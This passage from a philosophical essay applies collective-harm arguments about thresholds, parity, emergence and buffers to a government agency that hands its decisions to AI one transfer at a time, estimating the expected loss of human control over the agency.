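Another of Nefsky's examples adds chance events. Someone raises the voltage in a machine one nanovolt (a billionth of a volt) at a time, and a display shows only whole kilovolts. Near one kilovolt, a vibration or a change in the room might switch the display from 0 to 1 at any moment. Nefsky infers that nobody can say the display would have stayed at 0 without the last nanovolt. Chappell thinks she has confused the latest addition with a necessary one. Given whatever vibration actually occurs, there is a lowest voltage at which the display will change, and at one nanovolt less it would not have changed. The person may have passed that voltage a while before the vibration came. Kagan's correction about the 25th customer depends on the same distinction.

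An agency's ability to take its decisions back from AI might depend on luck, such as whether one retired clerk agrees to return or whether a supplier goes bankrupt in the wrong month. That makes the threshold impossible to predict, but not indeterminate. *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* makes this point against a referee who had argued that a fish population has no definite breaking point if its survival depends partly on luck.

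The water case is harder for Chappell to explain away, because the vague notion seems to be the one that matters there. In the comments under the 2013 post, a reader called Doug insisted that nobody cares whether two communities get the same number of molecules, and that only rough equality counts. Chappell admitted that this was a more compelling case, and suggested that perfect equality might be the fairest division, with every drop away from it very slightly less fair, or that there might be a sharp line between fair and unfair that nobody can locate. Chappell did not claim to have a conclusive argument for either suggestion.

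Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, asks what follows if the harm really is vague, and finds that three leading theories of vagueness all imply a threshold:

- On the *epistemic view*, vague words have exact boundaries that nobody knows. *Intuitionism and the Sorites Paradox* (2021) illustrates it with a series of colours in which yellow turns abruptly into orange at a point no observer can identify. What looks like a blur is only the observer's ignorance.
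- *Three-valued logic* adds "indefinite" to "true" and "false". The statement that the victim is in pain starts as false, becomes indefinite and ends as true. This replaces one sharp boundary with two.
- *Supervaluationism* counts a vague statement as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise. Some people might draw the line for "tall" at 178 centimetres and others at 180, but everyone who draws a line draws it somewhere. "There is a sharp boundary between tall and not tall" therefore comes out true, although no particular height is the boundary.

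If any of these theories is correct, Nefsky's doubts about a boundary are misplaced. But Gunnemyr denies that this saves Kagan's argument, because a boundary in the use of a word need not be a boundary in anyone's experience. Gunnemyr explains that, on the epistemic view, the exact point at which "in pain" begins to apply may depend on how English speakers use the phrase, so the victim could pass that point without feeling any difference. Triangulation does not guarantee a felt difference either. Between the settings that clearly feel like setting 0 and those that clearly do not, there may be a range where the victim is unsure, and the edges of that range may be just as unclear. Gunnemyr concludes that nobody has yet proved imperceptible difference cases impossible, although elsewhere in the thesis he accepts Barnett's reason for thinking that imperceptible harms are still harms.

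A transfer does damage only by changing what people can do, so a boundary that exists only in language would be of little use in analyzing delegation. Suppose the correct theory of vagueness implied that the word "disempowered" starts to apply to the agency at exactly 613 transfers. The agency would not lose 100,000 units by making the 613th transfer, just as a man's appearance would not change much when he lost the one hair that made the word "bald" apply to him.

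### Control as a matter of degree

One such ability is taking the decisions back. To give this a definite meaning, suppose it requires the agency to have people making all 1,000 kinds of decision again within twelve months, on its existing budget. Let *p*ₖ be the chance that the agency could do this after *k* transfers. In an invented case that fits the managers' 20 percent estimate, the chance is 100 percent before the first transfer and 80 percent after the last. The total fall is the sum of the falls at each step:

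*p*₀ − *p*₁₀₀₀ = (*p*₀ − *p*₁) + (*p*₁ − *p*₂) + … + (*p*₉₉₉ − *p*₁₀₀₀) = 0.20.

If every bracket were zero, the agency would be as safe after 1,000 transfers as it was before the first. The average fall is 0.0002, a fiftieth of a percentage point, and at least one transfer must lower the chance by that much or more. With 100,000 units at stake, an average fall costs

0.0002 × 100,000 = 20 units,

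the same as when the managers spread a 20 percent risk evenly over the steps. The interpretation has changed, though. On the earlier picture, a transfer almost certainly did nothing and had a tiny chance of ruining the agency. Here a transfer may do a small amount of real damage, by making recovery slightly less likely.

The chance of recovery need not fall by the same amount with each transfer. One transfer might account for most of the 20 points, perhaps because it removed the last team that knew how the old filing system worked. Another might raise the chance of recovery by freeing experienced staff to practise running services without AI. The calculation shows only that at least one transfer is harmful, so an official considering the transfer of parking appeals still has to find out what that transfer would do.

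The twelve-month limit is arbitrary, and with a limit of eighteen months the falls would come at different transfers. A critic might suspect that the vagueness has only moved from "disempowered" to the choice of deadline. But every deadline picks out something that matters to people. If a reversal takes an agency thirteen months instead of twelve, anyone who depends on it waits an extra month. Control differs in this way from a merely verbal boundary such as the one for "tall", because moving that line from 178 to 180 centimetres changes nobody's height.

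Disputes with the system give a second measure, which is even less vague because each dispute ends in a win or a loss. Suppose that 10,000 people a year appeal against the agency's housing decisions. While clerks still know the files, 3,000 of them win. After 1,000 transfers, the clerks can no longer find the system's errors and only 500 win, although the errors are as common as before. The other 2,500 households should have been given a home but were not. If a single transfer reduced the number of wins by one a year, the agency's statistics would not reveal it, because the total varies by more than that for other reasons. One household would still go without a home it should have had. Because the number of wins is a whole number, a drop from 3,000 to 500 must include a fall at at least one particular transfer.

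A reader of Chappell's post similarly suggested that each extra fish caught from the lake lowers the odds that the population will survive. Chappell replied that this would make it a triggering case, which ordinary expected-value reasoning can handle. Nefsky meant her case differently, but the reader's version is the better model for an institution deciding whether to delegate, because that decision depends mostly on the odds of being able to recover.

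Nefsky's view has more force for anyone who values control for its own sake. Kulveit and colleagues worry about human influence over society, which involves more than the number of successful appeals. Someone might hold that people need to be roughly in charge of their institutions, just as the two communities need roughly equal shares of water, and that they lose nothing of value when their influence falls from 90 percent to 89.98 percent on some scale. This view is compatible with the sum, but only if it concerns a value separate from the practical ones, because a fiftieth of a percentage point of extra risk matters whenever the possible loss is large enough. Hedden makes a related point about pain. He can allow that vague facts matter, so long as they are not the only facts that matter, and it would be odd to care about whether people count as "disempowered" but not at all about whether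 they can still correct a wrong decision.

The sum also works for only one measure at a time. A transfer might make recovery faster but more expensive. Without an exact rate for converting months into money, the agency may be unable to say that the transfer made its position worse overall, even if it could measure both effects perfectly.

### Harm that nobody notices

Imperceptible increases are hard to assess in the torture case because pain is an experience. If more current doesn't feel worse, it is hard to see what could be bad about it. Kagan limits this difficulty to harms that are experienced. He grants that some parts of a good life may go beyond what a person experiences, and that people could plausibly gain or lose those parts in imperceptible amounts.

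It seems possible to lose the ability to correct a decision without noticing. A family that would have won its appeal under the old arrangements is without a home whether or not anyone traces the loss to a transfer to AI made two years earlier. An agency can lose the ability to run its services without AI long before it tries to do so, and its staff may feel no different on the day that happens. People can also be wronged without noticing. Vance (2025) finds Parfit's general claim about imperceptible harm implausible but accepts that a Peeping Tom wrongs a victim who never finds out.

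Somebody who thinks that only experiences matter can reach the same result less directly. On that view, losing the ability to reverse a decision is bad only if it eventually makes somebody's life feel worse, for instance because a benefits system fails and nobody can repair it. A transfer that makes this more likely does no harm at the time, but it raises the chance of suffering that people will certainly notice, and the triggering argument requires only a raised chance of harm.

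Imperceptibility does affect the evidence. The torturers could ask their victim how it felt, and Arntzenius and McCarthy let the victim try every setting as often as necessary. But an agency's managers cannot sense a fall of 0.02 percentage points in the chance of recovering control, and staff who say they still feel in charge may be as poor a guide as the victim's "no" at setting 67. To learn how the chance has changed, the agency would have to try taking some decisions back, and a few trials could not reveal an effect as small as that of a single transfer.

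Some philosophers think that a case against such acts should not depend on finding thresholds. Gunnemyr finds it strange that a torturer's reason to leave the switch alone should depend on whether this victim's nerves register each increment, and *The Morality of Collective Harm* argues that an act can help cause a harm without making a difference to it. Parfit believed in imperceptible harms, but in a passage that Vance quotes, he suggests that it may be better to appeal to "what groups together do", since fewer people will dispute it. The official with the parking appeals would then have to stop trying to put a figure on this one transfer.

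## Expected harm when no step is worse than the one before

Nobody can measure how transferring parking appeals affects the agency, but the expected harms of its 1,000 transfers must add up to the expected harm of the full handover, whether or not there is a sharp point at which the agency loses control.

### What the steps must add up to

Let *H*ₖ be the expected harm of the agency's position after *k* transfers, counting every loss that might follow from it. With no transfers, *H*₀ is zero. The expected harm of the *k*th transfer is the amount it adds, *h*ₖ = *H*ₖ − *H*ₖ₋₁. Over the whole sequence,

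*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*₁₀₀₀ = (*H*₁ − *H*₀) + (*H*₂ − *H*₁) + … + (*H*₁₀₀₀ − *H*₉₉₉) = *H*₁₀₀₀.

Every figure except the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. The falls in the chance of recovery added up in the same way, but this sum also covers partial losses, delays and any number of separate thresholds.

The managers put the expected harm of the full handover at 20,000 units, an average of 20 for each of the 1,000 transfers, so at least one transfer must carry 20 units or more. Suppose 900 routine transfers carry only 5 units each, or 4,500 in total. The other 100 then carry the remaining 15,500, or 155 each. Since every transfer gains the agency 10 units, each routine transfer is worth making, but each of the others produces a net loss of 145 units.

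The sum doesn't show which group parking appeals belong to. The climate ethicist Avram Hiller handles the same problem for car journeys by giving each one a share of the total expected harm in proportion to its emissions. Nye, in *Why Should We Try to Be Sustainable?*, reports the result for a 40-kilometre Sunday drive. If emitting 1,840 tonnes of carbon dioxide takes one human life, the drive's 14.1 kilograms take about 5.4 hours of life in expectation. Hiller's method assumes we know of nothing but size that makes one emission more dangerous than another. That is reasonable for carbon dioxide, which mixes in the air, but an official usually knows a good deal about how parking appeals differ from child protection cases.

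The sum takes the transfers one at a time and measures how much harm each adds, given those already made. But an official may instead want to know what would happen if the agency made all the other transfers and left this one out. The answer can be zero for every transfer even though the total harm is enormous, as with the agency that loses control at 640 transfers but makes all 1,000. To use the sum to advise on one transfer, the official needs an estimate of how many others the agency will make.

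### Outcomes that no single scale can rank

The sum assumes that one number can describe how bad each position is. Ruth Chang, who introduced the idea of parity, gives examples in which this seems impossible. *Decision Making in the Face of Parity* (Schoenfield 2014) uses one about drinks. Someone may find that a cup of tea tastes neither better nor worse than a cup of coffee. If the two were equal in value, a little sugar that improved the tea would make it better than the coffee. Yet the sweetened tea may still be neither better nor worse than the coffee, in which case the original tea and the coffee are at parity.

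Parity can arise when several things matter and there is no exact rate for trading one against another. Pains that differ only in intensity cannot be at parity, so Hedden describes a second torture machine that produces two kinds of pain. With no switches on, the victim feels a throbbing pain of intensity 1. The first switch changes it to a burning pain of intensity 2, the second to a throbbing pain of intensity 3, and so on, until the pain is excruciating. Hedden stipulates that a burning pain is at parity with a throbbing pain one degree stronger or weaker, so no setting is worse than the one before it, although the last is far worse than the first.

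Scores make it easier to see how this is possible. Suppose people can reasonably disagree about which kind of pain is worse, and each can add at most 1.5 points for the kind they think is worse. The table shows how bad the first few settings are on the two most extreme views.

| Switches on | Pain | Badness if burning is worse | Badness if throbbing is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Throbbing, intensity 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
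| 1 | Burning, intensity 2 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 2 | Throbbing, intensity 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 3 | Burning, intensity 4 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 4 | Throbbing, intensity 5 | 5 | 6.5 |

On either view, two more switches always make the pain 2 points worse. A single switch makes it 2.5 points worse on one view and half a point better on the other, so no switch makes it worse on both. The effects of the single switches still add up to the total on each view, but with parity there is no step that everybody must agree is harmful.

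Delegation could follow the same pattern, because its gains and losses are of different kinds. Suppose an agency's auditors catch 90 of every 100 wrong decisions, and the agency would need 10 weeks to take its decisions back from AI. One transfer frees a few clerks to work as auditors, who now catch 91, but recovery would take 12 weeks. The next transfer pays for a reserve of trained staff, which cuts recovery to 11 weeks, but the decisions it hands over are harder to check, and the auditors catch only 89. Each transfer improves one measure and worsens the other, and there may be no exact rate for converting missed errors into weeks. After both transfers, the agency is worse off on both measures. After 40 such pairs, its auditors would catch half of the wrong decisions and recovery would take 50 weeks, yet an official could have defended each transfer as no worse than not making it.

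Hedden thinks climate change may be like this. A small increase in emissions leaves some people less comfortable and others more so, and it may affect who is born. Delegation is a less certain case, because a transfer that only removes a safeguard for a trivial saving makes the agency's position worse on any reasonable view.

*Brian Hedden on consequentialism and collective action* (2020), a critical commentary, objects that Hedden defines a triggering case too narrowly. On its wider definition, a group can cross a harm's threshold together even if no member crosses it alone. Two neighbouring switches on Hedden's machine seem to fit this definition. But the commentary measures each outcome by a single number and sets a cut-off, so if the group's members act one after another, one of them must take the number past the cut-off. That makes it an ordinary triggering case. Parity is a problem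 because a single number can't capture how the outcomes compare.

### Why the middle outcomes cancel

Hedden nevertheless argues that a torturer who doesn't know how many of the others will flip their switches has a reason to leave their own alone.

Suppose a torturer is deciding whether to flip one of a machine's three switches, and 0, 1 or 2 others will flip theirs, each with a probability of one third. The machine will end with 0, 1 or 2 switches on if the torturer refrains, and with 1, 2 or 3 on if the torturer flips. Both choices carry the same chance of ending with one switch on, and the same chance of ending with two, so those outcomes give no reason to prefer either choice, however anyone ranks them. The choices differ only in that refraining has a one-in-three chance of ending with no switches on, while flipping has a one-in-three chance of ending with all three on.

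For *n* people, let *V*ⱼ be the value of the outcome in which *j* of them flip. If every number of others from 0 to *n* − 1 is equally likely, the expected cost of flipping is

(*V*₀ + *V*₁ + … + *V*ₙ₋₁)/*n* − (*V*₁ + *V*₂ + … + *V*ₙ)/*n* = (*V*₀ − *V*ₙ)/*n*.

The expected harm from one person flipping is the value of nobody flipping minus the value of everybody flipping, all divided by the number of people. It is positive on any scoring that ranks nobody flipping above everybody flipping, as every reasonable scoring does.

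In the agency's case, the value of no transfers is zero and the value of all 1,000 is −10,000 units, including the gains. An official who considers every possible number of other transfers equally likely should therefore expect transferring parking appeals to do 10,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10 units of net harm. Spreading the risk evenly over the steps gave the same figure, but this calculation holds even if most of the damage comes between the 300th transfer and the 310th. It does require that only the number of transfers matters, so that any 300 leave the agency in the same position as any other 300. This assumption is more plausible for switches on a machine than for kinds of government decision.

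Hedden also states the result in terms of *stochastic dominance*. Refraining stochastically dominates flipping because it gives at least as good a chance of meeting any given standard of outcome, and a better chance of meeting some. This also applies to the original torture machine. If dominated choices are ruled out, even someone who rejects his argument from transitivity and thinks that no switch on that machine does any harm has a reason not to flip one.

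### Prospectism and LINK

When outcomes are at parity, the formula must use many sets of values, which agree wherever one outcome is plainly better than another and disagree elsewhere. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) developed a rule for such choices called *Prospectism*. It permits an act if, on at least one acceptable set of values, no alternative has a higher expected value. On every acceptable set, flipping a switch has a lower expected value than refraining, so Prospectism forbids it.

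Doody retells Hare's own holiday example in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*. A fair coin toss determines which of two closed boxes contains a voucher for a ski holiday and which contains one for a beach holiday. The chooser regards the holidays as at parity, and adding a dollar to either would not make the chooser prefer it. Someone then adds a dollar to the larger box. Each box offers a 50 percent chance of either holiday, but the larger one also offers a dollar, so under Prospectism the chooser must take the larger box.

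Schoenfield disagrees. She defends a principle she calls *LINK*, which says that if value is all that matters and someone is certain that neither option will turn out better than the other, neither option is required. The chooser knows that one box holds a ski holiday and the other a beach holiday, and that adding a dollar to either would not make it better than the other, so both boxes are permissible. Likewise, the torturer with the alternating machine knows that flipping one more switch will not make the outcome worse, however many others flip, so under LINK the torturer may flip it.

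Schoenfield argues that people use expected value because they care about how things turn out and do not know how they will. If they already know that a choice will bring no improvement, a theory that still requires it no longer reflects what they care about. She says such a theory has an "expected-value fetish" and compares it to a doctor who recommends spinach over kale when everyone knows that neither is healthier.

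Hare argues that every reason for taking the smaller box is also a reason for taking the larger one, and that the extra dollar is a further reason to take the larger one. Schoenfield replies that reasons do not always add up this way. Someone might choose the smaller box for the sake of whatever holiday is in it, and that is not a reason to take the other box. Doody finds Hare's defence stronger than Schoenfield does. Someone who took the larger box could explain the choice by citing the dollar, but someone who took the smaller one could cite nothing that didn't apply equally to both.

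But Doody has a different objection to Prospectism. Suppose the chooser can either pay 10 cents for the larger box or roll a die for free, getting the smaller box on one of the six numbers and the larger box on the other five. Both options give an even chance of each holiday. Paying leaves the chooser with 90 cents for certain, while rolling yields 83 cents on average, so Prospectism requires the chooser to pay. Yet rolling can never turn out worse than paying. Five times out of six, the chooser gets the same holiday and 10 cents more, and otherwise gets a holiday at parity with the one paying would have brought. That is a reason to roll, and it seems odd to call rolling irrational.

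This is a problem for Prospectism, but its rivals are no better off. Hare considered one alternative, Deferentialism. A review of his later book, *The Limits of Kindness*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains Deferentialism as the view that people may defer to their better-informed selves. On this view, a torturer who would have no preference after learning what everyone else had done need not have one beforehand. Hedden knows of no other full theory that yields LINK, but he finds the theory considerably more complicated than Prospectism. He concludes only that if Prospectism is correct, the torturer should not flip.

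LINK protects only an official who is certain that the transfer cannot make the outcome worse. If there is even a small chance that the transfer removes a safeguard without any real gain, the official can no longer rely on LINK to justify going ahead. Under LINK, managers who know that the position after 1,000 transfers is worse than the position after none may not choose the full handover in a single vote, although they may approve each transfer separately. The no-difference claim would then still hold as a claim about what officials may do, without any of them having rounded a small probability down to zero.

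### What the agency knows about its other steps

Prospectism permits a torturer to flip their switch even when they know exactly how many others will flip theirs. Suppose 777 others are certain to do so. The torturer's switch then changes a burning pain of intensity 778 into a throbbing pain of intensity 779. On the view that burning is worse, this is a slight improvement, and Prospectism permits flipping if it is better on at least one acceptable view.

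However, a fairly small amount of ignorance can be enough. If the torturer thinks it equally likely that 777 or 778 others will flip, refraining leads to 777 or 778 switches and flipping leads to 778 or 779. The middle outcome cancels again, leaving two burning pains to compare, one of them two degrees stronger. Flipping is worse by an expected 1 point on either view. With the scores in the table, Prospectism forbids flipping whenever the chance of 777 lies between one in six and five in six. Wider disagreement about the two kinds of pain would narrow that range. Hedden also concludes that intermediate cases generally depend on how uneven the probabilities are and how much parity there is.

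Unlike a torturer in a crowd, an agency knows how many steps it has already taken. An official who proposes the 601st transfer knows that 600 have gone before, and so cannot treat every total from 0 to 999 as equally likely. The original formula, which compares no transfers with all of them, therefore no longer applies.

The official may still not know how many transfers will follow. If every number of the other 399 remaining transfers is equally likely, the same cancellation gives an expected cost of

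(*V*₆₀₀ − *V*₁₀₀₀)/400.

The expected harm of a further transfer depends only on how much worse the agency's position can still become. If most of the damage has already happened, the expected harm is small, and if most of it lies ahead, the expected harm can be larger than the original average. A firm plan would remove the remaining uncertainty about how many transfers will happen. When managers have approved all 1,000 transfers and nothing is likely to stop them, the official is comparing 999 transfers with 1,000, and the last transfer is permissible if those two positions are on a par. The United Arab Emirates aims to move half of its government operations to AI within two years, which gives its officials some information about how many transfers to expect, though the target may not be met.

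The managers decide how many transfers the agency makes, so they do not need to guess what other people will do. They can compare stopping at 600 with going on to 1,000, and no rule about parity prevents them from preferring the better option. Hedden's result is more useful to an official who controls one transfer, or to one agency among hundreds that are handing over decisions.

### Harms that emerge from the whole

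Another objection is that the harm belongs only to the transfers as a group. In *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018) argue that nobody has a moral duty to avoid driving a gas-guzzling car just for fun, partly because climate harms are *emergent*, meaning that a whole has them but its parts do not. A pool of oil is slimy and yellowish, but a single molecule of oil is neither. They think that saying a single molecule of greenhouse gas increases climate harms is as misleading as calling a molecule of oil slimy. Someone could make the same objection about delegation, since an AI system that decides parking appeals does not disempower anybody by itself.

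Chappell's reply, in *Emergence and Incremental Impact* (2020), distinguishes a molecule in isolation from a molecule added to many others. One water molecule cannot be ice, and neither can 274, but 275 can form the crystal structure that ice requires. The 275th molecule makes ice possible, though it is not icy itself. Likewise, transferring parking appeals to AI should be judged by what it adds in an agency that has already handed over hundreds of other decisions.

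Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong had anticipated an appeal to probability. Adding oil to an engine makes a part less likely to fail, they wrote, but it is implausible that adding one molecule lowers the probability by 1 in 10²⁵. In *Emergence and Incremental Probability* (2022), Chappell answers with a version of the sum. Suppose a large drop of 10²³ molecules lowers the probability of failure by at least 1 in 100. At least one of the molecules must then lower it by

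(1/100) ÷ 10²³ = 1/10²⁵

or more. The first molecule may well do much less than that, but then some later ones must do more.

This reply refutes the claim that, because of emergence, the individual steps don't affect the odds. It also avoids the difficulty about parity, because the probability of one specified disaster is a single number even when people cannot rank the outcomes overall. It does not show that a typical molecule has the average effect. To reach that conclusion, Chappell adds the condition that people have no special reason to think they are unusually far from a threshold.

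John Broome defends a similar conclusion about the climate in *Against Denialism* (2019), arguing that each person's emissions may do harm and certainly do expected harm. *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"* objects that his argument proves too much and conflicts with his own defence of carbon offsetting.

Emergence can still matter for delegation, although it does not for greenhouse gases. Skjerve and Lavik (2019), in *Don’t Join the Joyride*, distinguish harms that depend on how many people act from harms that depend on how their acts fit together. In one of their examples, one person lights a petrol stove in a tent where someone is asleep, and another seals the vents. The sleeper dies of carbon monoxide poisoning but would have survived either act alone. They think climate change depends on the level of emissions, not on how individual acts fit together.

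An agency's transfers of work to AI may be dangerous only in combination. Suppose one AI system would pay the agency's invoices and another would audit the payments. As long as people do at least one of these jobs, they catch any serious fraud. Once AI does both, there is a 4 percent chance that a serious fraud goes unnoticed. Whichever job the agency hands over second adds the whole 4 percentage points. An official who tested each system by itself would find nothing wrong with either, but handing over the payments when there is an even chance that the audits will follow already adds 2 percentage points to the risk.

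## Why the next step may carry less risk than the average step

An official cannot infer the risk of handing over parking appeals from the average expected harm of 20 units a transfer. Budolfson's objection to the triggering argument is that people often know enough to put the chance of crossing a threshold far below 1/*n*.

### The T-shirt seller

In Budolfson's main example, Richard prints paper T-shirts in his basement and sells them online. The shirts cost very little to make and he does not mind waste, so he prints 20,000 every month, although for many years he has sold between 14,000 and 16,000. A neighbour buys the leftovers and burns them in a stove. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000 shirts in a month, he would print 25,000 the next month. The threshold is exact, so the 18,001st sale in a month would lead to 5,000 extra shirts.

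Kagan's reasoning about the butcher would give each customer a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering the printing of 5,000 extra shirts, which is one extra shirt in expectation. A customer who knows Richard's business should reject that figure, because a purchase triggers the larger print run only if exactly 18,000 other people buy a shirt that month, and sales have never come within 2,000 of that number. Budolfson concludes that the expected effect of buying a shirt is "essentially zero". He accepts that the purchase has some chance of mattering, so he is not making the mistake that *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* calls rounding to zero. He argues that 5,000 shirts multiplied by that chance is still almost nothing.

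Suppose monthly sales follow a bell curve centred on 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, so that about 95 percent of months fall between 14,000 and 16,000. The chance that exactly 18,000 others buy a shirt is then about 1 in 80 billion, and the expected effect of a purchase is less than a ten-millionth of a shirt. But this result depends heavily on the bell curve. Suppose there is also a 1 percent chance each month that a celebrity wears the shirt and sales land anywhere between 16,000 and 26,000. The chance of hitting the threshold rises to about 1 in a million, and the expected effect rises to 0.005 shirts. That is still 200 times smaller than the average effect, but about 80,000 times larger than before. Anyone who relies on a buffer therefore has to consider what could push the total far outside its usual range.

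The inference that Budolfson calls invalid runs as follows:

1. Some number of people, up to *n*, will act in a certain way, and *n* such acts would together have the effect *E*.
2. The person deciding does not know how many people will act.
3. So the expected effect of one more act is *E*/*n*.

The conclusion does not follow, because someone who does not know a number exactly may still know a lot about it. Richard's customer cannot say how many shirts Richard will sell this month but has good reason to think 15,000 is much more likely than 18,000. The argument would work with the added premise that no further evidence is available, but Budolfson thinks that premise is generally false. He thinks the chance of triggering an effect depends somewhat on how many people are involved, and much more on how far the current total is from the nearest threshold.

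He thinks real markets work like Richard's basement. Supermarkets and wholesalers always have some meat that goes out of date and ends up as pet food or animal feed, and this slack absorbs the effect of one shopper. He argues that the slack can be small as long as it is reliably there. A household that switches off its lights is similar, because the power company cannot detect the change.

### Buffers move thresholds

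Hedden replies that thresholds still exist when there are buffers, which help determine where the thresholds are and usually place them further apart. Kagan had already allowed that thresholds might be rare, and he expected a rarer trigger to set off a larger change. Budolfson doubts that the change grows enough to compensate. He observes that cattle ranchers tend to raise as many animals as they can afford, so even a purchase that moved the price by a cent would hardly affect the size of the herd. Hedden answers that this is true only in the short term, because lower profits leave ranchers with less to spend the following year and some may switch to sheep.

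A purchase can have an effect even when a shop wastes stock. *Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell, 2022) compares two imaginary grocers. Frugalmart orders exactly as many chickens as it expects to sell, while ProdigalCo orders a thousand more than it expects to sell and throws away the surplus. An extra sale changes the next order by the same amount at both shops.

Isaacs and colleagues also consider the idea that news of one purchase gets lost on its way to the farm. They cite an estimate that a million extra chicken purchases lead farms to raise about 760,000 more birds, a far larger response than we would see if most messages were lost. Suppose shops send their order changes to wholesalers by carrier pigeon, wholesalers pass them to farms by skywriting, and each method works one time in ten. Only 1 percent of the messages would reach farms, so farms would hardly respond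 even if a million people each bought another chicken.

Some buffers run down and others do not. *Against Inefficacy Objections* (McMullen and Halteman, 2018) draws this distinction for food. An egg producer might restock a warehouse only when it is nearly empty, so the size of the warehouse sets the distance between thresholds. A shop might throw away a fixed amount of food each week because preventing the waste would cost more than it saved, and one customer's choice does not change that amount. An agency with 40 reserve clerks could have either kind of buffer. If it lets one clerk go with each transfer, the reserve runs down like the warehouse and lasts for 40 transfers. If it hires and trains replacements, the reserve stays at 40.

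McMullen and Halteman expect competition to keep buffers as small as firms can get by with. Reserve staff cost money every month but are useful only in an emergency, so a firm with rivals or an agency under pressure to save money would have a similar reason to cut them.

Part of Hedden's reply does not apply to delegation, because the agency's loss does not grow when its threshold is further away. If the agency will go on to 1,000 transfers anyway, a buffer that moves the threshold from 300 transfers to 700 does not lower the total risk, but one that moves it beyond 1,000 removes the risk.

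The T-shirt example does not carry over fully either. Richard's sales start again from zero every month and end up in the same range, whereas an agency's transfers accumulate. If the agency is working towards 1,000, it will pass every lower number, including the threshold if there is one, so a wide buffer may make the next transfer very safe without making the whole handover safe.

### How much the decision-maker knows

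Hedden also argues that a shopper who knows that a supply chain contains buffers still knows almost nothing about where the resulting thresholds are. To conclude that a purchase has an expected effect close to zero, the shopper would need to know how the buffers work and how much everybody else is buying. Both facts are given in the story about Richard, but real shoppers don't know them, and Hedden doubts that even industry experts could locate the thresholds in the global chicken trade. Learning more will usually lower the expected effect of an act, because most acts are nowhere near a threshold. But someone who learns that they are right next to one should raise their estimate of the effect.

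Isaacs and colleagues calculate how much a customer would need to know, using an example from the philosopher Andrew Chignell. A restaurant chain orders a million chickens a month as long as it sells between 19.9 and 20 million sandwiches, and sales have stayed in that range for ten years. Even with that record, buying a chicken's worth of sandwiches causes more than 0.08 extra chickens in expectation. To bring the figure below 0.001, a customer would have to be over 99 percent confident that the month's sales would use between 996,000 and 999,000 chickens. Nobody can predict American chicken consumption nearly so precisely. With a forecast of 9.6 billion birds, and 95 percent confidence that it is right to within 20 million, they put the expected effect of buying one chicken at 0.68 or more. This is close to the average of 0.76 because the customer cannot tell which part of the range the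 true total will fall in.

Elections offer a way to check both sides' claims, because voters can use polls to estimate how far they are from the threshold. Suppose a million other people will vote, so that one more vote decides the result only if they tie. In a close race, polls might suggest that the better candidate will get between 48 and 52 percent, with every total in that range equally likely. There are about 40,000 such totals, so the chance of a tie is about 1 in 40,000, which is 25 times as high as 1/*n*. In a lopsided race, polls might put the candidate at 60 percent with a standard deviation of two points. On a bell curve, the chance of a tie is then about 1 in 13 billion.

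Budolfson is therefore right that nobody can calculate the chance from the number of people alone. Hedden accepts this, and agrees that consequentialism does not always require people to vote. They disagree about who has the necessary information. Budolfson thinks that voters may know too little about the candidates' lead for such a model to apply, but that the buffers in large markets are very reliable. Hedden, like McMullen and Halteman, thinks voters know more than shoppers do. This seems correct, since polls measure the distance to the threshold and shoppers have nothing comparable.

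An agency differs from both because it knows its total, say 600 transfers, but has to estimate the threshold from its staff lists, contracts and recovery exercises. Voters know the exact threshold but are unsure of the total.

The agency's managers also control how many transfers it makes and can deliberately keep a safety margin. In a footnote, Hedden grants that ignorance would not be enough to support Kagan's figure if somebody had arranged for the total to stay well away from any threshold. He sees little reason to expect this in farming, where many producers act independently and none controls world output. Budolfson's objection therefore fits a well-run agency better than the meat market. It does not fit a whole society in which thousands of organisations delegate separately, because nobody sets the total or keeps track of the margin.

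### A break-even chance for the agency

In *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Causal Impotence*, Aylsworth and Pham use a version of a thought experiment by Norcross to show when an expected harm outweighs a gain. A chocolate mousse owes its flavour to a chemical that comes only from tortured puppies. One restaurant tortures a puppy for every 10 orders, and a more efficient one does so for every 100,000. A customer should refuse the mousse if the harm to one puppy, multiplied by the chance that the order triggers it, is greater than the extra pleasure of eating mousse instead of a vegan chocolate bar. This is probably true at the first restaurant. At the second, the chance of triggering the harm is about the same as an average American driver's chance of killing someone in the next month, which few people regard as a reason to stop driving.

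The condition for the agency is the same. If *g* is the gain from a transfer, *L* the loss in a catastrophe and *p* the chance that the transfer triggers it, the transfer has a positive expected value when *pL* is less than *g*. The break-even chance is

*g*/*L* = 10 ÷ 100,000 = 1 in 10,000.

| Chance that the step triggers the catastrophe | Expected harm | Gain | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
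| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 10 | −90 |
| 1 in 5,000 (the average) | 20 | 10 | −10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 10 | +9 |

If good evidence puts the chance for parking appeals at 1 in 100,000, the official should recommend the transfer.

The official needs to show only that parking appeals carry less than half the average risk, but meat eaters would need a much stronger argument. Hedden points out that a purchase that caused only about 0.01 extra chickens in expectation would still be ruled out if a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of a hundred chicken dinners. Delegation would be more like the chicken case if the loss were much larger. With a loss of 100 million units, the break-even chance would be 1 in 10 million, and a chance of 1 in 100,000 would mean an expected harm of 1,000 units.

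What could justify a figure as low as 1 in 100,000? The agency has only 1,000 kinds of decision, so it could not find the figure by counting failures. It would have to argue from the way its buffers work. Suppose that one transferred system in 100 will at some point go seriously wrong. The agency then loses control only if human reviewers miss the fault, the remaining staff cannot do the work themselves, and a tested procedure for restoring the old arrangements fails. If each of these buffers fails one time in ten, independently of the others, the chance is

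1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1 in 100,000.

Much depends on the word "independently". In a small agency, the same dozen people might review the system's decisions, stand ready to take over the work and run the recovery exercises. If they all leave for better jobs, the three buffers fail together. If that happens one time in ten, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 and the expected harm is 100 units. An official who is 90 percent sure that the buffers are independent, and otherwise expects them to fail together, should put the expected harm at

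(0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 100) = 10.9 units,

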